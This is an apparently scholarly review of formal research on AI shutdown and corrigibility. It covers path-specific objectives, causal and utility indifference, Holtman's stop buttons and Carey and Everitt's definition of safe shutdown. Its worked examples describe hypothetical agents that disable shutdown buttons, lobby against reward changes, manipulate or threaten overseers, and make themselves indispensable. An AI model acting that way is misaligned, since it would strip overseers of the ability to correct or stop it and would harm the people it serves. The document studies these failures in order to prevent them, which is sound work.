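Many of the remedies described so far follow the same design. The designer finds a causal path through something the agent should not exploit, such as the overseer, the shutdown instruction or the agent's own reward function, and scores the agent as if its action had no effect along that path. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues generalized this design as the path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. They showed that a range of earlier proposals fit it.

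| Proposal | What the score holds fixed | Value it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Later reward functions | Today's reward function |
| Redesigned recommender | The user's later opinions | Opinions before the system influenced them |
| Counterfactual reward modelling | The user's feedback | Feedback that a safe policy would have received |
| Causal indifference | The shutdown instruction | Both possible instructions, with weights the agent treats as given |

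They also include decoupled approval, proposed by Uesato and colleagues in 2020, in which the overseer rates an action other than the one the agent took, so an action that corrupts the ratings gets no credit for doing so.

### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

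They give several reasons why a variable might be subtle. There may be no ethical way to rank its values, as with people's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. If the variable is the program that calculates the reward, the agent may be able to switch off any reward for behaving well. The law may also forbid rewarding the agent for influencing the variable, as it might with the price of an asset. Another system may use the variable to measure the agent's performance, so the designers may want the agent to leave it alone.

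An overseer's decision to request shutdown fits this description. A designer who could write down exactly when the overseer should request it would have much less need for the overseer.

### How to score an action

In the running example, the agent earns 10 whenever it keeps running, so it averages 6 if it leaves the shutdown button alone and 9 if it disables the button.

Now suppose the designer treats the button signal as delicate and leaving the button alone as the default action. The designer scores any other action by calculating the reward with the signal set to what it would have been under the default. Disabling the button still reduces the reward by 1, but the calculation has the signal coming on 40% of the time anyway, so the score is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Leaving the button alone scores 6, so the agent chooses that.

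In general, if *a* is the action, *ā* the default and Z the delicate variable, the agent maximises

E[U(*a*, Z(*ā*))]

where Z(*ā*) is the value Z would have taken under the default. Nothing the agent does now can change Z(*ā*), so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. If the agent acts many times, Z stands for the delicate variable at every later step, and the calculation also has to assume a policy for the agent's later actions.

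Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z(*ā*). The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable usually changes. The designer can also hold the variable at its present value, which is reasonable if it would not have changed much. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

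When a task lasts more than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine the score. The agent's first action changes the rest of the world, which then affects the reward both directly and through the delicate variable. To calculate the score, the designer needs the consequences of the actual action along the direct route and the consequences of the default action along the route through the delicate variable. No experiment can produce both at once. A simulator can compute them, but without one the designer has to make further assumptions.

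### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way.

If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value, the agent gains nothing by pushing the person, because the calculation still places them on the path afterwards. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

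They then made the agent choose a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. When they subtracted 11 for each push, to represent what the designers really wanted, this agent averaged 0.9 and the ordinary one averaged −1.

Adapting to accidents is useful in most tasks, but it is less desirable with a shutdown button. If the button broke by accident, an agent of this kind would take the fault into account in its plans and have no reason to repair it.

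### The recommender experiment

The main experiment uses Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks learn to predict which articles users will click on. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Without any correction, the systems gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

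Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but considered it fair for a good service to try to win their loyalty. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy so that it no longer rewarded changes in preferences. One version used the users' initial preferences, another used the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

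Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a graph. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate system shows people the same topics more often, which makes their preferences drift faster even if the system has nothing to gain from it. Krueger and colleagues' method, which moves each system to a different group of users at every step, ran into the same problem. It reduced drift early on by slowing learning, but it eventually made the systems more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

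The experiment supports the limited claim that removing an incentive can reduce an agent's influence with little loss of performance. It also illustrates the side-effect objection of 2021. The simulation made the designer's job easy, because the researchers had written the rules by which preferences change and could read every user's preferences exactly.

### Causal indifference

This design was applied to shutdown before it was stated in general form. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. The agent takes the probability of a button press under the policy it actually follows, and holds that probability fixed when it compares the policy with alternatives. A policy is optimal if no alternative scores better with the probability fixed in this way.

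Taylor's example is a game with four actions. The middle column shows whether somebody ends up pressing the shutdown button.

| Action | Button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

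An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, in which case shutting down would have been better. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would have been better. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random with equal probability. Each then scores 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. The agent has no reason to touch the button, but it behaves strangely, shutting down half the time when nobody has asked it to.

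Carey and Everitt later wrote causal indifference in a form that avoids this circularity by fixing the weights of the two cases in advance. The agent maximises

E[N | do(no request)] + E[S | do(request)]

where N and S are again the normal and shutdown utilities, and "do" means that the calculation sets the instruction by intervention. This is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's first action to the instruction. The agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a request, but it has to do well in both cases, so it prepares for both.

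Causal indifference fixes the worst fault of utility indifference, which gave an agent writing software for construction machinery no reason to include a shutdown command. Suppose including the command lowers normal utility by 1, and machines that keep running after a shutdown request lower S by 100. A causally indifferent agent weighs both losses, so it includes the command.

The agent also ignores evidence about what the people around it will do. A commenter on Taylor's post described an agent that sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin lands heads, somebody will press a button that makes paperclips the thing to value. If it lands tails, staples will be the thing to value. A sensible agent would make the product that matches the coin. A causally indifferent one always makes whichever product has the higher value, because it calculates as if the coin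 had no bearing on the button. For the same reason, an agent that sees its overseers heading for the shutdown button would not start winding down a dangerous process.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes two more faults. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. If it gives equal weight to the cases where the button is and isn't pressed, it will accept a bet that wins 2 if nobody presses the button and loses 1 if somebody does, even when somebody is almost certain to press it.

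The other fault is more serious. When the agent plans for the case where the button does not go down, it includes situations in which people push the button and it fails. Those people may then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which would reduce its normal utility. The objective removes only the incentive to influence the button, so the agent still has reason to prevent this resistance, perhaps by manipulating people beforehand.

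### Holtman's stop buttons

Koen Holtman, who had criticised the analysis of the mobile game, developed a series of stop buttons while working outside the group. His *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function, including with one that makes it stop. Each time they replace it, the agent receives a balancing term equal to the future reward it loses. This form of utility indifference makes the agent plan as if its present reward function will last for ever.

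Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. At first, the agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth step, people decide to change the reward for a petrol car to −2. In each step, the agent can make 10 cars of either kind, or make 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. Lobbying for one step reduces the agent's reward by 2. If this delays the decision by one step, the agent can earn up to 20 in that step instead of 10 from electric cars. The agent lobbied when the design lacked the balancing term, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the change altogether. Once the term was included, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying would have been.

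In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) replaced the balancing term with a pair of causal influence diagrams. One represents the real world, where the agent learns, and the other represents an imaginary planning world, which the designer deliberately makes inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one. For a stop button, the designer leaves the stopping mechanism out of the planning world. People in that world can still press the button, but this doesn't stop the agent, so it gains nothing directly by preventing a press. For the input terminal, the designer redraws the arrows so that every future reward depends on the terminal's present signal. The resulting agent behaves exactly like the one with the balancing term, but its construction is easier to follow.

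Holtman acknowledges that the agent could still have a reason to keep people from the button. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening people into helping make them. The people in the planning world still believe the button works, so threats are more effective if the agent first blocks their way to it. The agent would then do the same in the real world. Holtman therefore adds other safeguards, including a time limit and a mechanism that stops the agent if it expects to achieve suspiciously much. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which sets out an earlier version of the button, similarly presents corrigibility methods as one layer of safety among several, as in a nuclear plant.

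### A button worth 0.5 in spare parts

Holtman also repeats a worry from Soares and colleagues, that an agent might take its stop button apart because the parts are useful. Suppose that in the running example, the parts are worth 0.5, so disabling the button adds 0.5 to the agent's score instead of subtracting 1. With the signal held at its untouched value, leaving the button alone still scores 6. Disabling it now scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 = 6.5, so the agent disables it, and the overseer's next request has no effect.

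The agent has no reason to protect its shutdown button, so it will destroy the button for even the smallest gain. It does not do this to avoid shutdown, and would do the same if the button did nothing. Soares and colleagues had asked for a system that tends to repair its safety measures, and this agent falls well short of that.

The result depends on where the designer blocks the path. The calculation so far fixed the signal, which comes after the button, so the button's condition made no difference. A designer could instead fix the overseer's request, which comes before the button, and reward shutdown separately, as in causal indifference. Suppose that after a request the agent earns 10 for stopping and 0 for carrying on, and that it cannot receive the request if it has disabled the button. With the original probabilities as fixed weights, leaving the button alone scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 ×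 10 = 10. Disabling it still scores 6.5, because the agent gets the parts but fails to stop when asked, so this agent has a good reason to keep the button working.

An agent that treats the shutdown request as outside its influence has no reason to make sure that the request is well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, manipulating the overseer brings the agent a small additional reward, but it can also stop the overseer from requesting shutdown when shutdown would be better. Both the utility-indifferent and the causally indifferent agent manipulate the overseer for the small reward, then obey whatever instruction they receive. The human gets an average utility of −1/4, when shutting down would have given 0. Whether indifference leads to safe shutdown therefore depends on further conditions, which Carey and Everitt set out in 2023.

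### Impact incentives

The programme addressed this gap with the impact incentive, a concept that covers side effects. In the 2024 thesis, Carey defines it by comparing optimal behaviour with a baseline policy. The designer chooses the baseline, a distance measure and a threshold. A variable carries an impact incentive if every optimal policy, in at least one situation, moves it further than the threshold from where the baseline would have left it.

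The baseline here is leaving the button alone, and the distance is 1 if the signal differs from its baseline value and 0 otherwise. When disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1, an agent with the path-specific objective leaves it alone, so there is no impact incentive on the signal. When disabling the button raises utility by 0.5, every optimal policy disables it. The signal then stays off on occasions when it would have come on, so there is an impact incentive on it. There is no instrumental control incentive on the signal in either case, so only the impact incentive distinguishes the harmless agent from the one that disables its button.

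The concept also helps with an example from Christiano that resembles his earlier one about a system that acts on predictions. If a Q-learning agent is described as maximising reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of the world. If the same agent is described as maximising its own estimate of that reward, its effect on the future state becomes a side effect and that incentive disappears. The future state meets the graphical criterion for impact incentives under both descriptions. Carey concludes that the choice of model needs more research, because an influence that counts as a side effect can still be finely tuned to the agent's goal.

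However, the new concept is weak as a test on a diagram. A diagram with one decision allows an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the decision can affect both that variable and the utility. Nearly every variable an agent can affect meets this condition. As long as the agent can affect its reward, the arrows alone can rule out an impact incentive on the button signal only if the button is impossible to tamper with. Path-specific objectives had been attractive because they did not require a tamper-proof button.

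After detecting an impact incentive, the designer still has to remove it. One option is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. If the designer subtracts λ whenever the signal differs from the baseline, disabling the button for parts scores 6.5 − 0.4λ, and the agent leaves the button alone if λ is more than 1.25. But the penalty makes the agent's utility depend on the signal again. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent now gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. For example, if the agent's work alarms the overseer into requesting a shutdown that they would not have requested under the baseline, the agent has a reason to block the request.

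Carey advises choosing between the two methods according to the kind of change one wants to prevent. A recommender with a path-specific objective won't try to radicalise its users, but it will let political campaigners do so. A recommender with an impact measure will suppress the campaigners' posts. However, an impact measure requires the designer to know how the variable should behave, and a variable is often delicate because this is hard to know. Identifying an impact incentive also doesn't establish whether the influence is good or bad, since an agent that honestly reports its own mistakes changes the overseer's decisions too.

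### What a designer must know

To use a path-specific objective, a designer has to know which variables matter and how they affect one another, and has to observe the delicate variable well enough to predict how it would have changed without the agent's influence. This is harder for an overseer's beliefs than for a button, because engineers can't inspect beliefs directly, and Farquhar and colleagues name psychological states as a hard case. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour. Impact measures can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the overall distribution of outcomes under two policies, which experiments can measure, instead of estimating what would have happened on a particular occasion.

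The designer must also choose the default. In the button example, the obvious default is to leave the button alone. For an agent that reports to its overseer every day, the default might be silence, a routine summary or a full account of its mistakes, and each implies a different estimate of when the overseer would ask it to stop.

Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding which variables are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. In their experiment, they allowed the recommender to seek users' loyalty but not to change their tastes. An agent under human oversight needs a similar line between persuading its overseer with good evidence and exploiting their trust.

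## 2023: A definition of safe shutdown and what it takes to meet it

An agent with no incentive to influence its shutdown button may still dismantle the button for parts or leave its overseer badly informed. Removing incentives had therefore not settled what safe shutdown requires. In *Human Control*, presented at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Carey and Everitt defined safe shutdown by how the agent behaves and what happens to the human. They then checked the existing designs against this definition and found that none met it without strong assumptions.

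### A request between two decisions

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a structural causal influence model in which one agent makes two decisions. A path of arrows leads from the first decision to the human's request, then through the second decision and the shutdown to the human's utility. The first decision covers whatever the agent does before the request, such as shaping a conversation or building other agents. The second is how the agent responds to the request.

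The model has separate variables for the decision to obey and for the shutdown, because an agent can try to stop and fail. For example, it may have created subagents that keep working, and the system counts as shut down only once they have stopped too. A human can also shut an agent down by pulling the plug, whatever the agent decides. The human may follow any rule in making requests, and the model includes the human's own utility, with 0 as the neutral level.

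The definition covers a single yes-or-no instruction. Carey and Everitt think solving this case is probably key to solving the general one, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. A longer interaction can be treated as a separate shutdown problem at each moment, with the current choice as the second decision and everything earlier as the first.

The running example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation and half do not. If the chatbot continues, users who value the conversation get a utility of 1 and the others get −1. If it stops, all users get 0. Without its influence, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they do not value the conversation, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite.

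```
Manipulate or not ------> Request - - - - -> Obey or not ------> On or off
   (decision)                ^                (decision)             |
                             |                                       v
                       User's values ------------------------> User's utility
```

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if it always shuts down on request:

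P(shut down | do(request)) = 1

Here "do" again means that the calculation imposes the request by intervention, so the agent must shut down in response even in circumstances where the human would not have asked. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, which requires only that the agent never ignore a request that actually occurs. An agent that persuaded its user never to ask would pass this weaker test, even if it would have ignored a request.

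Obedience is little use if the human gives the wrong instruction, so the agent must also ensure that the human is vigilant. Let *x* be everything the human can observe when deciding whether to request shutdown. Let U be the human's utility, and let U_off be what that utility would have been if the agent had shut down, with everything before the shutdown unchanged. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever

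E[U | *x*] < E[U_off | *x*]

Both averages depend on the agent's policy, including what the agent will do later. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. For example, a human who always requests it is vigilant without any information. Knowing more about the agent's plans allows a human to be vigilant with fewer requests.

These two conditions leave a loophole, because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent takes over a town's water supply. The town is 5 worse off than before while the agent runs, and would be 10 worse off if it stopped. A well-informed official will not ask it to stop. The agent is obedient and the official is vigilant, but the town still loses 5. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution:

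E[U_off] ≥ 0

The agent in the example fails this test because shutting it down would leave the town at −10. Since caution is a condition on an average, an agent can meet it even if some shutdowns do harm, as long as others do enough good.

A policy that meets all three conditions is shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt's formal variant of corrigibility. The table uses their utilities to test five chatbot policies for obedience and vigilance. All five are cautious because stopping is worth 0 to every user.

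| Chatbot's policy | Users' average utility | Obedient? | Users vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect users and obey | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate users and obey | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| Manipulate users and do the opposite of what they ask | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Respect users but never stop | 0 | No | Yes |
| Always stop | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot that manipulates its users and obeys them does the most harm, because it talks only to people who would rather it stopped. Another chatbot manipulates its users and does the opposite of what they ask. Its users ask for the reverse of what they want, yet they count as vigilant because the definition depends on what the agent will actually do. A user who dislikes the conversation asks for more of it, but the chatbot stops anyway, so the missing request to stop does no harm.

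A chatbot that always stops is shutdown instructable, even though it is useless. The three conditions limit harm, but usefulness depends on the rest of the design.

### Why the human does not lose on average

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The proof considers each situation the human might observe. If the agent's conduct would leave the human worse off than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets exactly what shutdown gives. Otherwise the human does at least as well as with shutdown. Averaged over all situations, then,

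E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

Unlike the earlier incentive results, this one does not assume that the agent acts optimally or even maximises anything, so it applies equally to a trained neural network whose goals nobody knows.

The same argument also limits the average harm from an overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer of an obedient agent fails to request a necessary shutdown in one case in 100, and each failure leaves the human at most 10 units worse off than shutdown would have. The human's average outcome then falls by at most 0.1 units. Occasional inattention is tolerable when the possible losses are small, but this limit is not reassuring if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

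### Stopping without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever the human would otherwise be worse off, whether or not anyone asks it to. Such an agent would usually rely on what it had learned about people's preferences from earlier interactions or other data.

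Any policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial, by almost the same proof. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned. The reverse holds only for the weak form of instructability. Even then, the agent must be cautious, able to bring about its own shutdown, and too unsure of the human's values to rule out that shutdown is better, and it must not shut down every time. Such an agent can stop at the right times only by letting the human give an accurate instruction and then following it.

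The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned. Its manipulation reverses the user's request, so it can infer what the user really wants. Users get an average utility of 0.5, the same as with the honest chatbot, but they have lost control of the conversation.

### When the human's values change

Carey and Everitt separate the two chatbots by asking what would happen if the users changed their minds. Alexander Turner had proposed this test in 2020 under the name non-obstruction, and suggested that passing it was the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis had commented that corrigibility might be the only way to pass it.

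The test requires specifying possible changes in the human's values and how each would change the human's behaviour. For example, a user who comes to like the chatbot may no longer ask it to stop. A policy is non-obstructive if, under every such change, the human does at least as well as they would if the agent shut down.

The theorem covers changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. A policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This partly confirms Dennis's suggestion.

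The proof in one direction is short. Obedience concerns what the agent does once somebody imposes a request, so it does not depend on the human's values or habits. Vigilance is assumed to hold after the change, so by the earlier argument the human does at least as well as with shutdown.

Conversely, suppose the agent would disobey a request in some rare situation. We can then imagine a human who makes the request in that situation and for whom the agent's disobedience is catastrophic. However rare the situation, a large enough loss makes the agent worse than shutdown. A similar example works if vigilance sometimes lapses. This is why Carey and Everitt's conditions require obedience and vigilance with probability 1.

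The dishonest chatbot fails the test if its users care only about being obeyed. Suppose continuing is now worth 1 to a user who asked the chatbot to continue and −1 to a user who asked it to stop. The dishonest chatbot keeps talking to exactly those who asked it to stop, so users average −0.5, when shutting down would have given them 0. With the honest chatbot, users still average 0.5. Carey and Everitt use this kind of change in users' preferences to prove that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction.

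The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance excludes some worrying cases. A user who has always liked the chatbot counts as vigilant even without paying attention, because there is never a reason to stop it. If that user's values shift, the same inattention could become dangerous, but the theorem does not cover that change. It also does not rule out an indispensable agent. The agent that runs the water supply passes the test because the town would be even worse off without it.

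### Indifference and the missing premise

Carey and Everitt proved that utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutdown, produces a weakly shutdown-instructable policy under four conditions:

- Both instructions remain possible whatever the agent does.
- Shutting down is harmless on average under every policy.
- Any first decision that is best for the agent's normal goal, assuming that no request will come, leaves the agent able to obey.
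- Any such decision also leaves the human vigilant.

The agent also needs a large enough penalty for staying on after a request.

Causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for both instructions, has a weaker requirement for obedience. An obedient policy only has to exist, because the agent avoids first decisions that would prevent it from obeying, such as creating subagents that will not stop. If the policies that score best by the agent's objective also ensure vigilance and caution, the resulting policy is fully shutdown instructable, so the agent would have obeyed a shutdown request even when none comes.

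Carey and Everitt call the step from indifference to vigilance a bridging assumption. This assumption easily fails in the chatbot example. Suppose the chatbot normally earns 1 for carrying on, plus 0.1 if it manipulates the user, perhaps because its manipulative messages also advertise a product. Under either kind of indifference, the chatbot manipulates users for the extra 0.1 and then obeys them, so the users average −0.5. If manipulation instead cost the chatbot 0.1, it would not manipulate them, and they would average 0.5.

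The chatbot is equally indifferent to shutdown in both cases. Its users' safety depends on a small detail of its reward unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt's counterexample, in which an overseer gets an average of −1/4, has the same structure. The two theorems therefore prove that an indifferent agent obeys, but they assume vigilance and caution.

### Learning what the human wants

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has a reason to keep the human informed if it needs the human's answer to infer what the human wants. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent is shutdown aligned if it can work out the human's values exactly before its second decision, knows everything else the human has observed, and controls its own shutdown, and if the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

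Carey and Everitt suggest that the agent could then become weakly shutdown instructable through the earlier result about uncertainty. But the two results are hard to combine, because one requires an agent that knows the human's values and the other requires an agent that cannot rule out that shutdown would be better. They acknowledge that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

Outside them, the agent may do well by overruling people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues' finding that an agent acting on the inferred preferences of an imperfectly rational human can outperform one that follows the human's literal instructions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later extension of the off-switch game in which even an agent that wants what the human wants can resist shutdown because it knows something the human does not.

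Overruling people is dangerous when the agent's model of them is wrong. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent asks a human which of three options they prefer, one of which is shutdown. Manipulating the human brings a small benefit but also distorts the answer, shifting it by one option for some people and by two for others. The agent decides which kind of person it is probably dealing with, manipulates them, and decodes the distorted answer.

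An agent that manipulates the human gets an expected utility above 2/3 if it is right about the person, but if it is wrong, it always chooses the wrong option and gets −2/3. An agent that does not manipulate the human and follows the answer gets 2/3 with either kind of person. This safer policy gives up a small gain but does not depend on a correct theory of how manipulation works.

### An algorithm that needs the answer first

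Carey and Everitt also propose their own algorithm, constrained optimisation. The agent pursues any goal its designers choose, but only through policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If at least one such policy exists, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. The proof is immediate because the algorithm uses the definition as its constraint.

The result can still be useful. Suppose the chatbot's goal is to talk as much as possible. The constraints allow it only to respect and obey users or to stop every time. Only the first policy, the honest one, involves any talking, so the chatbot chooses it.

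But to apply the constraints, the designers have to know when the agent's conduct would leave the human worse off than shutdown, and how well off shutdown would leave the human. Both depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt say that instruction would then be unnecessary, or at least much less useful, although it could still help with non-obstruction. They accept that an algorithm that relies on this function is not a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible system is supposed to help when its designers have got the utility function wrong.

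| Algorithm | What it achieves | Main assumption or input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Pursuing the normal goal leaves the human vigilant and the agent able to stop | Manipulates for an unrelated gain, or creates subagents that do not stop |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The policies it favours ensure vigilance and caution | Manipulates for an unrelated gain |
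| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent can learn the human's values exactly | Overrules the human because of a wrong model |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | The human's true utility function | Designers do not have this function |

Earlier work looked for ways to remove an agent's incentive to influence a shutdown button. The 2023 results show that this is enough only if something else makes the human's requests reliable, so the difficulty has moved to the human's judgement. Formally guaranteeing reliable requests requires knowing what is good for the human.

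Carey and Everitt list some partial substitutes for that knowledge. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or developers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Indifference methods could remove an incentive to lie, and tools for examining a model's internal workings could help detect lies. To support caution, developers could use existing methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of the definition because it requires vigilance with probability 1.

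Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but the agent has to understand what counts as shutting down. Unplugging a simple system is enough. But suddenly stopping a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and stopping one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt want the agent to end its influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly, which is much harder to specify than an off switch.

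In the 2024 thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance. In particular, nobody has worked out how to give an AI system an incentive to provide all the information its overseer needs.

### What the definition still gives

A designer can use the definition without the algorithm to find what a safety method leaves undone. For example, a reliable off switch contributes to obedience but does not help the human decide when to use it. Honest reports contribute to vigilance but do not prevent an agent from becoming indispensable.

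The definition is also easier to test than one based on motives. It concerns the agent's behaviour and its consequences, so testers do not need to see inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. Engineers can check obedience by issuing requests at unexpected moments. They can also measure vigilance and caution in a simulation where they have written the human's utility function. Outside a simulation, both are much harder to measure, for the same reason that constrained optimisation is hard to use.

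Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human. The same system could be shutdown instructable with an attentive expert but not with a tired one, because the tired expert could miss a problem that the attentive one would notice. A test result would therefore apply only to the people and setting involved.

The 2023 conditions for safe shutdown match three of the four requirements from 2015 fairly closely. An obedient agent assists with shutdown. It must also keep the shutdown mechanism working, since a request that never reaches the mechanism will not stop the agent. The system counts as shut down only when its subagents have stopped, so it cannot avoid shutdown by delegating its work to them.

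The match is looser for the requirement not to manipulate or deceive the programmers. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or silence to avoid shutdown. But it can influence the human's mood, preferences or other instructions, as long as it does enough good that the human has no reason to stop it. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, or even into being vigilant.

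Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent not to attempt manipulation, which is a requirement about its intentions. Carey and Everitt think that formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Their behavioural definition avoids this, but an agent that tries to deceive its overseer and fails can still be shutdown instructable, although most people would want to know about the attempt.

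### Later definitions and replies

Some later researchers have kept intentions in the definition. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Carey and Everitt's conditions, by contrast, allow an agent to cause shutdown requests, since a vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

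*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) agrees with them and drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests, because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also specifies when the agent should comply, since the desirable response may differ between settings. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition has no exceptions, although they accept that designers will sometimes have to limit users' control to prevent harmful requests.

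*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simpler definition than shutdown instructability, which it describes as stronger and more nuanced. Under the simpler definition, an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Shutdown instructability rules out both behaviors by requiring obedience and vigilance. The simpler definition can accommodate caution if researchers count only harmless shutdowns as safe.

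*Corrigibility Transformation*, which modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, adopts the three conditions as further requirements for corrigibility. The transformation provides only obedience. The goal that developers start with has to ensure that the human is well informed and that shutdown is harmless. This division is sensible, but it leaves open how to meet those two conditions, which depend on the human's values.

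*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead starts from the 2015 criteria, which it counts as five. It proves that an agent maximising a single reward function cannot satisfy all five across the whole class of decision problems in which it can shut down or tamper with its reward. Its alternative, as *The Oversight Game* describes it, ranks objectives in strict order and provably meets corrigibility criteria without requiring the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. Constrained optimisation similarly keeps the safety conditions separate from the goal the agent maximises.

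## 2022 to 2026: From diagrams drawn by hand to trained agents

The incentive results assume an agent that perfectly maximises the utility in its designer's diagram. A trained system may pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded, or have no stable goal. From 2022, members of the group worked on what experiments can reveal about a system's goals and its knowledge of cause and effect. Checking that an AI accepts shutdown requires knowing about both, because a system that leaves its off switch alone may have no reason to disable it, or may not have learned that it could.

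### When a system counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone does not qualify, because it would keep the same policy if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

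The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy board of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time, going left would be better. A mouse that learns to switch is responding to the consequences of its choice, which identifies that choice as a decision.

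In a further experiment, the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Engineers could run the same experiment on a shutdown button by disconnecting it, so that pressing it no longer stops the agent, and training the agent again. If the agent had learned to disable the working button but leaves the disconnected one alone, it was disabling the button to keep running. The retraining is necessary because a trained policy usually does not count as an agent under this definition, since it no longer adapts once training ends. The agent is the policy together with its training process. Each experiment would be expensive for a large model.

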